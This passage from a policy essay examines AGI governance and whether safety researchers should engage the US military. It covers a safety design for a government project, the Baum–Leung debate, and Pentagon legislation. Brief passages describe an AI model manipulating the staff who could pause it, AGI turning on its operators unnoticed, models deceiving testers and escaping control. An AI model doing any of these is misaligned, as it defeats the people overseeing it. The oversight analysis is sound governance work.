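Forethought also doubts that rising training costs will leave only one project anyway, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs. Forethought prefers to improve whichever arrangement exists, because it thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each is larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

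Some arrangements fall in between. A central body could train the basic models and test their safety, then leave companies to adapt and sell them. Or companies could keep training their own models but need a central body's approval before building much more capable ones. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers another possibility, in which several countries develop AGI together.

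### A design for a safer government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised government AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Her proposal, based on interviews with AI safety and governance experts, has seven features.

Information escalation is meant to get warnings to leaders quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent reports could use something like CRITIC, the American system for intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical information to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also challenge decisions anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to settle the disagreement.

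The pause protocols would let even a junior member of the technical staff stop a training run, much as a Toyota worker can halt a production line. One designated person would carry out the order and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, which should limit sabotage by insiders. The project would also stop at fixed points, such as before training, before internal use of a model and before giving it access to more systems, and could continue only after the technical teams presented a safety case.

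A civilian-led board would judge these safety cases. Congress would give it binding powers, and the riskiest decisions would need a supermajority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities, has less power because the Department of Energy may reject its recommendations. The proposed board would decide only whether the technology was safe, not how the country should use it. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, since members who feared China might accept a less convincing safety case.

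Under the audit and risk monitoring feature, internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk did not also assess it. These estimates would be very rough, because there is no established method for making them.

A geopolitics division would track foreign projects and plan for crises such as a stolen model or a threat of war. It would be separate from the developers, who might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster.

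The verification project would look for ways to check compliance with an international agreement to limit AI. It would be based in a national laboratory outside the main project's secret core, which would make it easier to work with other countries.

Finally, a plan for automated research would limit how much AI could speed up AI development. If AI made the work 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The board would also have to approve the limits on what AI systems could do without human permission.

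These features address many of the problems with a secret military project, but they would delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A government that started the project to win a race would be tempted to weaken the rules rather than pause. Congress could also apply most of these rules, including the common threshold for pausing, to private companies.

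### When each arrangement would be safer

A government project would probably be safer if companies could not protect their model weights even with government help, and if a large lead over China gave the project time to stop. It would also need a board that could overrule its leaders, inspectors whose careers did not depend on it, and a legal duty to share the benefits widely. A civilian agency could meet these conditions more easily. A military would be a better choice only if it ran the project more like the Navy's reactor office than the bomber force of the 1960s, and if commanders accepted that safety staff could delay the work during a crisis.

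Private development would probably be safer if the government protected the companies' model weights, set a common limit on dangerous training and gave independent inspectors access. The companies would also have to stay close enough in capability to check each other's power, without being so desperate to win that they ignored the limit. People who worry most about a coup have the strongest reason to prefer private development, while those who think a single misaligned system could kill everyone have the weakest.

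Neither a military project nor private development would be safe if developers could not align AGI and thought they had no time to stop. A military project would face less competition at home than private companies would, but it might provoke a foreign rival. In that situation, an agreement with China to slow down would probably reduce the risk more than changing who ran the American laboratories.

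## Should safety researchers approach the military at all?

A warning about AGI might make military officials more careful, or it might persuade them that AGI is a weapon worth having. In *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (2018), a discussion at an effective altruism conference, Jade Leung and Seth Baum debated which was more likely. Baum had published his count of the world's AGI projects the year before. Leung, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was studying relations between technology firms and defence agencies.

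### Baum's case for talking

Baum summed up the usual objection as a worry that officials who are told AI could take over the world and kill everyone will hear only that it could take over the world. He doubted that this mattered much, because officials who worked on AI had already heard the idea. It had been in the headlines for years, partly because of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He said anyone who thought such awareness was dangerous should also ask whether publishing that book had been a mistake.

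Baum rarely mentioned superintelligence to officials. They tended to think it was impossible or too distant to matter, and he expected them to dismiss him too if he raised it. Instead he talked about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm, which is as much a problem for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as for AGI. He thought officials could easily understand this message, and that it was unlikely to push them in the wrong direction even if they did little with it.

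Baum found nuclear weapons a good way into the subject, since he already knew some of the specialists and their vocabulary, and they were used to thinking about unlikely but extremely severe disasters. The United States was developing a stealth bomber that could fly without a crew, but he expected the Air Force to keep people on board for nuclear missions in case something went wrong. Someone who accepts that precaution already accepts that a reliable machine can fail in unexpected ways.

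Leung asked how this would reduce the wider risk from AI. Baum answered that it was a good way to introduce the idea that AI might not do what people want. But an officer who worries about unintended harm may conclude that he needs a more reliable weapon. Baum's message gives him no reason to avoid building AGI, or to worry about what his own government might do with it.

### Leung's two axes

Leung thought there was little useful to discuss with the military in 2018 and a lot of potential for harm. She traced the disagreement to two questions, which she called axes.

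One disagreement is about how competent militaries are. Some people think defence organisations could do nothing dangerous with AI on their own. Others think a military that understood what AI could do could develop it or take control of it. Leung thought militaries were more competent than most people believed, and that it was safer to assume so anyway.

The other axis is whether officials warned of a long-term risk are open-minded enough to take it seriously or use what they hear to seek an advantage over rivals. Leung saw plenty of precedent for the second response and none for the first.

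The military's competence and its likely response to a warning matter most in combination. An incompetent military can do little harm with a warning, even if it badly misreads the message. A competent one might be the most useful audience if it took the risk seriously, but it would be the worst if it saw only an opportunity.

Baum replied that members of defence communities, even within one country, differ in technical skill, ideology and interest in the subject, so researchers should get to know them and learn who reports to whom before raising anything sensitive. Leung agreed that trust takes a long time to build, which is a reason to start early. But she doubted that outsiders could pick the right listeners, or that their message would pass up the hierarchy intact to someone who makes decisions.

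She was less worried about warnings themselves, because she thought an official who didn't care about a risk would just ignore it. She also supported publishing measurements of AI progress, partly because intelligence agencies could collect them anyway. She worried more that officials would learn what AI could do and want it. But it is hard to explain the risk without explaining the capability, since any claim that AI could overpower humanity is also a claim about how powerful it could be.

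### Attention hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many ways to try and must work out which are the most promising. Experts who discuss their worst fears make that search easier.

So Baum's point that officials had already heard of runaway AI doesn't fully answer the objection. An official may have heard of 50 possible future weapons. If worried scientists ask to see him about one of them, he learns which one they think is most powerful.

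Al-Qaeda's interest in biological and chemical weapons is an example. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that it had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Keeping quiet can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Bostrom argues that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary infers that the idea is valuable. If AI safety researchers suddenly stopped publishing on some topic, intelligence analysts might draw the same conclusion.

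### What happened when physicists warned governments

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. They told him that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be interested. Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first grant for experiments was only $6,000. The letter helped to start the American programme, but the government committed itself to a large one only two years later, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practical. The letter is an imperfect example of attention hazard, because Szilard wanted the government to act.

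Physicists who asked for restraint had much less success. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. The two leaders decided to keep the secret and make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. In May 1945 Szilard took a similar warning to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage, which is very close to the reaction Leung feared.

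In June a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. Within a week, four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and refused them. They sent it through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it. General Groves held it up until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

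This history suggests that governments listen to scientists who offer them a weapon and ignore those who ask them not to use it. But the Franck Report and the petition came at the end of a long war, when the government had already spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb, and the scientists disagreed among themselves. The scientists might have had more influence earlier, and they did have more with Congress after the war, when their lobbying helped defeat a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy.

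There is also a precedent for the response Leung considered unprecedented. Before Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to the government that such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, also favoured ending the programme. The government accepted restraint largely because it seemed to serve the country's military interest.

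That argument would be harder to make about AGI, which officials may expect to give them something they lack. But Bostrom offers a version of it, in which a country that is already far ahead can lose by rushing because its discoveries leak and speed up its enemies too. Such a country may keep its advantage longer by advancing only as fast as it must to preserve an acceptable lead.

### A worked example

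Whether a warning does more good than harm depends heavily on what the military already believes. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose that a briefing has a 5% chance of making a military more cautious, and that this caution would be worth 10 units. If the military was not already interested in AGI, the briefing also has a 10% chance of alerting it in a way that does 10 units of harm. If it was already interested, the briefing does no harm. Let q be the chance that it was already interested. The expected value of the briefing is

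(0.05 × 10) − (1 − q)(0.10 × 10) = 0.5 − (1 − q) = q − 0.5.

| Chance of prior interest | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.45 |

On these numbers, researchers should talk to the military if it is almost certainly interested in AGI and stay away if it probably isn't. Baum and Leung could agree on every number except q and still reach opposite conclusions, if Baum thought q was high and Leung thought it was low.

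The result is fragile, because the example assumes that a briefing cannot harm a military that is already interested. If extra attention makes such a military more determined, the answer can change. Suppose the briefing has a 5% chance of causing the same 10 units of harm in that case. With 95% prior interest, this adds an expected harm of

0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.475,

which turns the total of +0.45 into −0.025.

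The example also leaves out the chance that a bad briefing makes officials unwilling to discuss the subject for years, that a foreign government hears about the meeting and speeds up its own work, or that military money changes what researchers are willing to say. Nor does it include the risk that, if safety researchers stay away, officials may hear about AGI only from people who want to race.

### The case for involving the military

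In later debates on internet forums, supporters of engagement have stressed what the US military could contribute. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, has a budget of billions of dollars a year and has funded research on unlikely disasters. If it paid for alignment research, developers would not have to divert their own money or staff. The military is also experienced at keeping secrets, which would help if the aim were to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

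The military may help AI safety more by lending it legitimacy than by funding it. Policies to slow AI or restrict dangerous systems need public support, and a general who says that AGI could escape human control is harder to dismiss than an activist who says the same thing. If the military will be important in AGI anyway, it also seems better for its leaders to understand the risks before they have an AGI project to defend.

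Some supporters of outreach think it would require persuading only a few people. They describe the military as more than a thousand partly independent headquarters, and guess that perhaps ten of these could give AI risk enough money and standing for others to take it seriously. Sceptics reply that the military has to be hard for outsiders to steer, since foreign intelligence agencies would otherwise exploit it. Even an office that researchers win over may lose interest when its commander moves on, which officers typically do every two or three years.

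Another objection is that if American commanders visibly cared about preventing an AI disaster, China could demand concessions in return for its cooperation. But the concessions might well be worth making if China accepted real limits on dangerous AI in exchange. A more ordinary danger is that the military would spend a lot on alignment research and get little for it, because managers rewarded activity rather than results.

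### The case against

Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist, objected to a post on an AI safety forum seeking researchers for military alignment work. He calls militaries the worst possible actors in terms of misuse, and compares the post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference. In his view, the point of military alignment is to let an army build AI that is as dangerous as possible while keeping it under control. He thinks safe AI also needs firm moral principles, such as respect for peace and the law.

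The usual reply is that militaries will use advanced AI whether or not safety researchers help, so refusing to help only makes those systems less well aligned. This argument is convincing if the military would deploy the same system anyway, but less so if commanders are holding back because they don't trust the system. In that case, researchers who made it more reliable would remove the reason for holding back.

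Researchers who work with the military can also lose their independence. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* argues that safety advocates without security clearances will no longer know about the most advanced work, let alone influence it. Those with clearances may know about a danger and be unable to tell anyone outside. The post acknowledges that people inside the military might push for better alignment, but says the public might not learn the result until it is too late.

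Khlaaf and West's criticism of arms-race talk among safety organisations suggests that capture can happen without security clearances. They still address defence themselves, arguing in the military's own terms that poorly tested models harm US national security and that military AI must comply with the laws of war. As with Baum's approach, an official can accept their argument without believing in AGI.

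The broadest objection is that warnings about AI have tended to speed up its development. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who fear AI have only accelerated it in the past and are on track to do so again. OpenAI's founders, for example, set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about unsafe AGI, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. A government convinced of AI's importance might likewise fund military AI research.

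Some people hope to avoid this by telling officials that the real race is to solve alignment, but that message still presents AGI as an enormous prize for the winner. Officials can also tell more easily whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer, so the money would tend to go towards capability.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants more work on AI safety but thinks predictions that AGI is near are unrealistic. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames those predictions for persuading the government to believe in AGI and "to try to seize the tech". His claim is hard to confirm, because Pentagon officials, for example, could have wanted Anthropic's two limits removed without believing in AGI.

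In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht worries that policy researchers increasingly ask how best to arrange a takeover of AI by the national security establishment rather than whether it should happen. He points to technical and political barriers to such a takeover. A researcher who tells the Pentagon that it will inevitably run AGI development may make that outcome more likely. Explaining one specific danger, such as the theft of model weights, carries less of this risk.

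### How one military writer received the idea

Zweibelson (2026) takes the danger of extinction very seriously in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a long article on AGI that Marine Corps University Press published in February. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die. He also explains that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might decide to pursue a different purpose and turn against its operators without their noticing.

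Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist, proposes a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war. Eschatology is the study of final things, and he argues that a conflict over AGI could be the last one humans fight, because AGI would then end or transform humanity's ability to wage war. His article opens with a story in which American and Chinese AGI systems destroy each other and leave humanity with seventeenth-century technology.

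But Zweibelson also calls AI "the greatest weapon system humans shall ever create" and wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI. He recommends sanctions, controls on chip exports and keeping critical infrastructure on American soil. He thinks a lead of three to six months over China might be too short to manage the risks, while one or two years could give the United States time to advance more carefully. He suggests that a country about to lose the race might consider a nuclear first strike.

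The article supports both sides of the 2018 debate. Zweibelson relies on published books and essays, including Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's, so he did not need a private briefing to learn about runaway AI, which is Baum's point. But Zweibelson took in the warning about extinction and still concluded that his side must build AGI first. This suggests that Leung's second axis is too simple, because a military reader can understand the risk well and also see AGI as a weapon.

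His conclusion contains a tension, because if AGI might destroy whoever builds it, winning the race is valuable only if the winner uses its lead to make the system safe. Zweibelson admits that fear of China could make the United States reckless. He considers an agreement to stop AGI from being built, but doubts that authoritarian states would accept real restrictions. He is one writer and his article isn't policy, but its publication shows that a military press now considers AGI, including the possibility that it could kill everyone, a respectable subject.

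### Has 2026 settled Leung's concern?

Researchers can no longer keep the general idea of AGI from the US military, because Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to think about it. In the worked example, the Pentagon is now much closer to 95% prior interest than to 20%. But a researcher can still create an attention hazard by pointing to something specific, such as a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

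Leung's caution about competence looks reasonable, although the Pentagon isn't known to have trained a frontier model. She also worried that the military could take control of AI that others had developed. The dispute with Anthropic showed that the Pentagon will use its legal powers against a developer, even if a court later rules that it misused some of them.

How officials respond to warnings is less clear. In September they rejected a call for the whole industry to slow down, which fits Leung's fear, but they might be more receptive to a narrower request. As Baum would point out, a few senior officials also do not speak for everyone in the department.

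Few other defence ministries have said anything public about AGI, and some may have given it little thought. A researcher who gave such a ministry its first serious briefing would be much closer to the 20% case, where even an accurate, well-meant warning could do more harm than good.

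## What could outreach to one's own military consist of?

Outreach means efforts by people outside a military to change how it understands, funds, governs or builds advanced AI. There are at least six methods, and nearly all the public examples are American.

| Method | Who acts | Decision it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about unreliable AI | Researchers who know the military's vocabulary | Which tasks the armed forces give to a machine |
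| Placing people in defence posts | Technical specialists, and groups that help them find jobs | What advice commanders get and which rules their staff draft |
| War games | Think tanks, with officials as players | What the department plans to do in a crisis |
| Military funding of alignment research | Research agencies, contractors and researchers | Which safety problems the military pays to solve |
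| Testing and purchasing rules | Officials who buy AI, and the experts who advise them | Whether a model is fit for use |
| Legislation | Advocacy groups and members of Congress | What the department must study, test or report |

It is hard to tell whether any of these has worked. A defence ministry has its own reasons to want reliable machines, so if it adopts a safer rule after a researcher's briefing, it might have done so without the briefing.

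### Warning about unreliable AI

In his discussion with Leung, Seth Baum described a way of talking to officials about unintended harm that starts well before any warning. He studied military aircraft closely enough to know where automation matters. Better AI may help a fighter pilot win a dogfight, but it does little for a slow bomber, which is the aircraft Baum associated with nuclear weapons. A researcher who knows this can see that the Air Force may want AI most where a mistake would not be the most catastrophic. Baum also went to Washington regularly and got to know people informally.

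The next step is to choose a system that officials already worry about. Baum suggested the AI in vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and the security of the computers that connect the nuclear forces to their commanders. The researcher explains how a machine that passed its tests can still fail in a situation nobody foresaw. An official who agrees then has to write a binding requirement, for example that a person confirm every launch order, and testers have to check that the system meets it. Baum said much more about the first steps than about the last.

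Baum reported that officials were receptive, but he gave no example of a decision that changed as a result. The Air Force already expected to keep a crew on nuclear missions. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise fits his message, but there is no public evidence that AI safety researchers brought it about.

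Official documents now use similar language. President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Under software rules that took effect in September, the Pentagon's developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change AI makes to a safety-critical function (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Baum's method targets this kind of decision.

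Both documents are also meant to speed up the use of AI. The method may therefore prevent accidents with today's systems without making anyone more careful about building AGI.

### Placing people in defence posts

Jim Mitre helped set up the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and now directs RAND's work on global risks. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he says that technologists who worry about AGI are "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many national security specialists aren't up to speed on AI. People with careers like his can explain each group to the other.

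A specialist who takes a defence job usually has to wait for a clearance, learn who makes decisions, and then draft papers for someone else to sign. Drafting gives junior staff more influence than their rank suggests. For example, a civilian analyst can include testing a model for deception in a plan that a general approves, even though she can't order the general to do it.

High Impact Defense, an effort connected with the effective altruism movement, mostly moves people from the military into other work. John Fogle started it to help people from military backgrounds find careers that do a lot of good. Its new head, a British officer who works in AI security, is considering several directions, including career advice, a newsletter, and recruiting senior officers to lead civilian projects. The idea closest to outreach is to connect researchers with military experts. A researcher studying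 AI and war would get answers from someone who had served, and that person might learn why the researcher was worried.

High Impact Defense faces mundane obstacles. Its new head is a lieutenant who would find it awkward to offer a job to a brigadier with 25 more years of service. Much of the useful knowledge is classified. The organisations that might hire veterans already get a very large number of applications. It is not known how many people High Impact Defense has placed, or whether any of them changed a military decision.

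The Pentagon also places technical experts in its own units. Its GenAI.mil Task Force works with formations such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Air University reports that Hegseth plans to recruit from industry and universities through a federal scheme called Tech Force. But the GenAI.mil Task Force exists to speed up adoption, so a safety specialist who joined it would probably be judged on how many soldiers used the tools.

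There may be more room for specialists in the department's less fashionable work on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI office faced workforce problems in this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the office address them. A specialist hired there would at least have safety in the job description, though a new secretary could still abolish the post.

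### War games

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of "Day After" simulations that the centre has run for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. RAND used the same name in the 1990s for exercises on nuclear and cyber crises, in which players dealt with an imagined emergency and then returned to the present to ask what the government should have done beforehand. Philanthropic gifts help pay for the centre's work.

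An AGI game is meant to change crisis plans, such as whom the defence secretary calls if a model escapes, or what he does if China seems about to build AGI first. It can also show players that easing one danger can make another worse. Mitre's examples are a crash programme and a moratorium.

The number of games RAND has run shows that people want to play them, but not that anyone changed a plan afterwards. For a game to change a plan, a player has to take the lesson back to the office responsible for the plan, and that office has to rewrite it.

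War games have changed minds at the top of the Pentagon before. In 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly took part in a nuclear war game called Proud Prophet. In the game, attempts to keep the war limited ended in an enormous nuclear exchange. Paul Bracken, a strategist who was involved, later wrote that this led officials to drop some of their more extreme ideas about limited nuclear war.

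A sponsor can also reject a result it dislikes. In Millennium Challenge, a huge American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the US fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, partly because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the next stage.

Games about AGI have a further weakness. Their designers must decide what AGI can do, so the results are not evidence about real AGI. Players will conclude that they should have raced harder if the first country to build AGI gets an unbeatable weapon, but they would draw a quite different lesson if the American system turned on its makers.

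### Military money for alignment research

DARPA is funding a small trial called AICRAFT, which pairs alignment researchers with professional engineers. AE Studio, the company running the trial, planned to select six researchers from those who applied by 27 March 2026. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project over two weeks and receive $1,000, while the engineers would spend at least 60 hours working on the researcher's idea. AE Studio believes that alignment researchers have more ideas than they can test, and that ordinary machine-learning engineers, of whom there are many more, could do most of the testing.

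The six pilots guarantee only 360 hours of engineering, or nine weeks of one person's work. The organisers mainly hope to persuade the government to pay for alignment research on a much larger scale. AE Studio would recommend the best pilots to DARPA for another three months, and someone at DARPA would then have to approve a full programme. Developers or the military would also have to use what the researchers found. It is not known how the pilots turned out or whether DARPA extended any of them.

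One reply to Mordechai Rorvig's objection to AICRAFT is that the project's money is for basic science, so its researchers are not building weapons. The Pentagon funds basic science (category 6.1) separately from applied research (6.2) and technology development (6.3). But the category doesn't determine who uses the results. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would be as useful in a targeting system as in a hospital.

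AE Studio also argues that military needs will advance alignment, because an army can't deploy a system that hides its aims or behaves unpredictably outside the laboratory. This is a good reason to expect military and safety interests to overlap partly, though more on loss of control than on misuse.

Potential applicants asked practical questions that matter at least as much, including who would own the results, whether they could publish them, and whether they would get the code and data as well as a report. One also asked what DARPA thinks the alignment problem is. Making today's language models more dependable is a different task from controlling AI that designs its own successors, and a funder who cares only about dependability could spend a great deal without helping to control such AI.

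### Testing and purchasing rules

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA orders the Pentagon to develop one method for assessing the AI models it uses. The defence secretary must create a team, led by the department's AI chief, with members from the armed services, the combat commands and the offices that buy equipment. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the timetable:

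| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose offices to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and hand its duties to another office |

The method has to cover performance, testing, security, documentation of how developers built the model, and "compliance with ethical principles". If it works, every official choosing a model will have to look at the same evidence, and developers that want the contract will have to produce it. This could influence training without an order from the Pentagon, because companies train for the tests their customers use.

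The timetable is slow compared with Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into service. A model released on 9 January 2026, the date of his strategy, could have been in use for almost 16 months before the method existed and for nearly two years before anyone had to apply it. By then the department would probably have replaced the model several times. Trump's June directive also ordered national security agencies to update their purchasing within 120 days so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find it unclear how the department will reconcile this directive with section 1533.

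They also point to a gap in the law's coverage. A system is "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. A model that 30 officers used to plan nuclear strikes could therefore be exempt from mandatory assessment, and so could an experimental model far more capable than anything in service.

Congress set no minimum standard for passing, so the department decides how strict to be. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, expects that the department may carry out the NDAA section less cautiously than the wording suggests, given Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

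The department can make purchasing rules powerful when it wants to. In October 2026 it issued contract language to enforce Trump's order against "woke AI". A company may have to document its model's training and safeguards, and must answer a complaint about a biased output within 15 business days, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The department can treat a failure to fix the problem as a breach of contract.

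The same kind of clause could require evidence that a model doesn't deceive its testers. But whoever controls the rules chooses the standard, and some standards are very hard to test. In *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks what "objectivity" would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets.

### Legislation: from Rounds's bill to section 1535

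Kraus notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has come through the NDAA. An outside group that wants to change the Pentagon's behaviour therefore usually tries to get a paragraph into that bill. It has to persuade a member's staff, the committee, and then the negotiators who combine the House and Senate versions. If the paragraph becomes law, the department still has to comply, and Congress has to check that it does.

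On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) records one co-sponsor, a Democrat. The idea was already on its way into law without that bill. On 9 July the Senate Armed Services Committee, of which Rounds is a member, had approved its version of the NDAA by 26 votes to 1 (Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*). Section 1626 of that version provided for an AGI steering committee, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*.

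The final NDAA became law on 18 December 2025 with the committee in section 1535. Its wording had changed a good deal since the summer, as a comparison of U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) with AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) shows:

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
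| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | "Risk-informed" adoption, governance and oversight, with technical guardrails as well |
| Human control | Not mentioned | Human decision-making, and ways for people to override AI |
| Money | May include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
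| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

The enacted version puts more emphasis on safety. It also gives the committee a new first duty, to write a policy for evaluating and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study adversaries' progress toward it, and plan defences against their use of AGI.

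With the definition dropped, the department can't avoid the subject by arguing that AGI is impossible, because the first duty covers any system beyond the current ones. But it can choose a definition of AGI that makes the problem look distant. The law also doesn't set a date for judging which systems are "existing", and some models that would have counted as futuristic when Congress passed it are probably already in service.

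The law names 13 officials to the committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members are the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the department's AI chief. The defence secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department. No scientist or developer from outside the department is a member, so an alignment researcher would have to reach the committee through its members' staff.

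### What has the committee done?

The secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that he had done so or that it had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one is weak evidence of delay. No later public evidence is known to settle the question. The first clear evidence should come from the committee's report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, because the unclassified part has to be public.

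Even if the department met the deadline, the committee would have had time for only three or four of its required meetings before the report. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that such busy officials will send subordinates, who might write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later. After the report, the committee continues until the end of 2027 with nothing further to deliver.

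An earlier body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had a much better start. Congress created it in 2018 with $10 million and 15 members, including technology executives, according to AIwire's *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019). Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon announced the commission's first meeting in a press release. The steering committee has more authority inside the department than an advisory commission could have, but much less time to think.

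At least one senator has taken an interest. On 3 March 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Hegseth to ask for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He proposed six subjects, including whether AI that improves AI could give one country a lasting lead, how China's leaders think about the risks, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre.

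These are useful questions, and the last would matter to any future agreement. But all six are framed around competition with China, and none is about how the Pentagon would keep control of its own systems, although the law covers that. If Banks continues to pay the committee the most attention, its members may write mostly for him. This is a risk of using legislation for outreach, because the people who got the paragraph into the law don't choose who follows it up.

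### Who gets the credit?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group founded by former congressman Brad Carson, says it helped shape the House and Senate texts that became section 1535 and helped section 1533 survive negotiations between the two chambers.

The group's claim about section 1533 is modest. *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025) reported that the Senate committee had already asked for the assessment team by July 2025, so the group is taking credit for protecting the idea rather than inventing it. The group doesn't name anyone who wanted the section removed, or anyone who changed their mind. Advocacy groups have donors to impress, but this one also depends on congressional staff who would know if it exaggerated, so the claim is probably at least partly true.

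Even a true claim may describe a small effect. Suppose the group's help raised section 1533's chance of surviving from 70% to 85%. That increase of 15 percentage points could still be excellent value if the section prevents one serious accident.

Section 1535 covers the more important subject for AGI, since section 1533 applies mainly to models already in use. But Congress can more easily check progress on section 1533, which has a named leader and four deadlines. The secretary must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each task.

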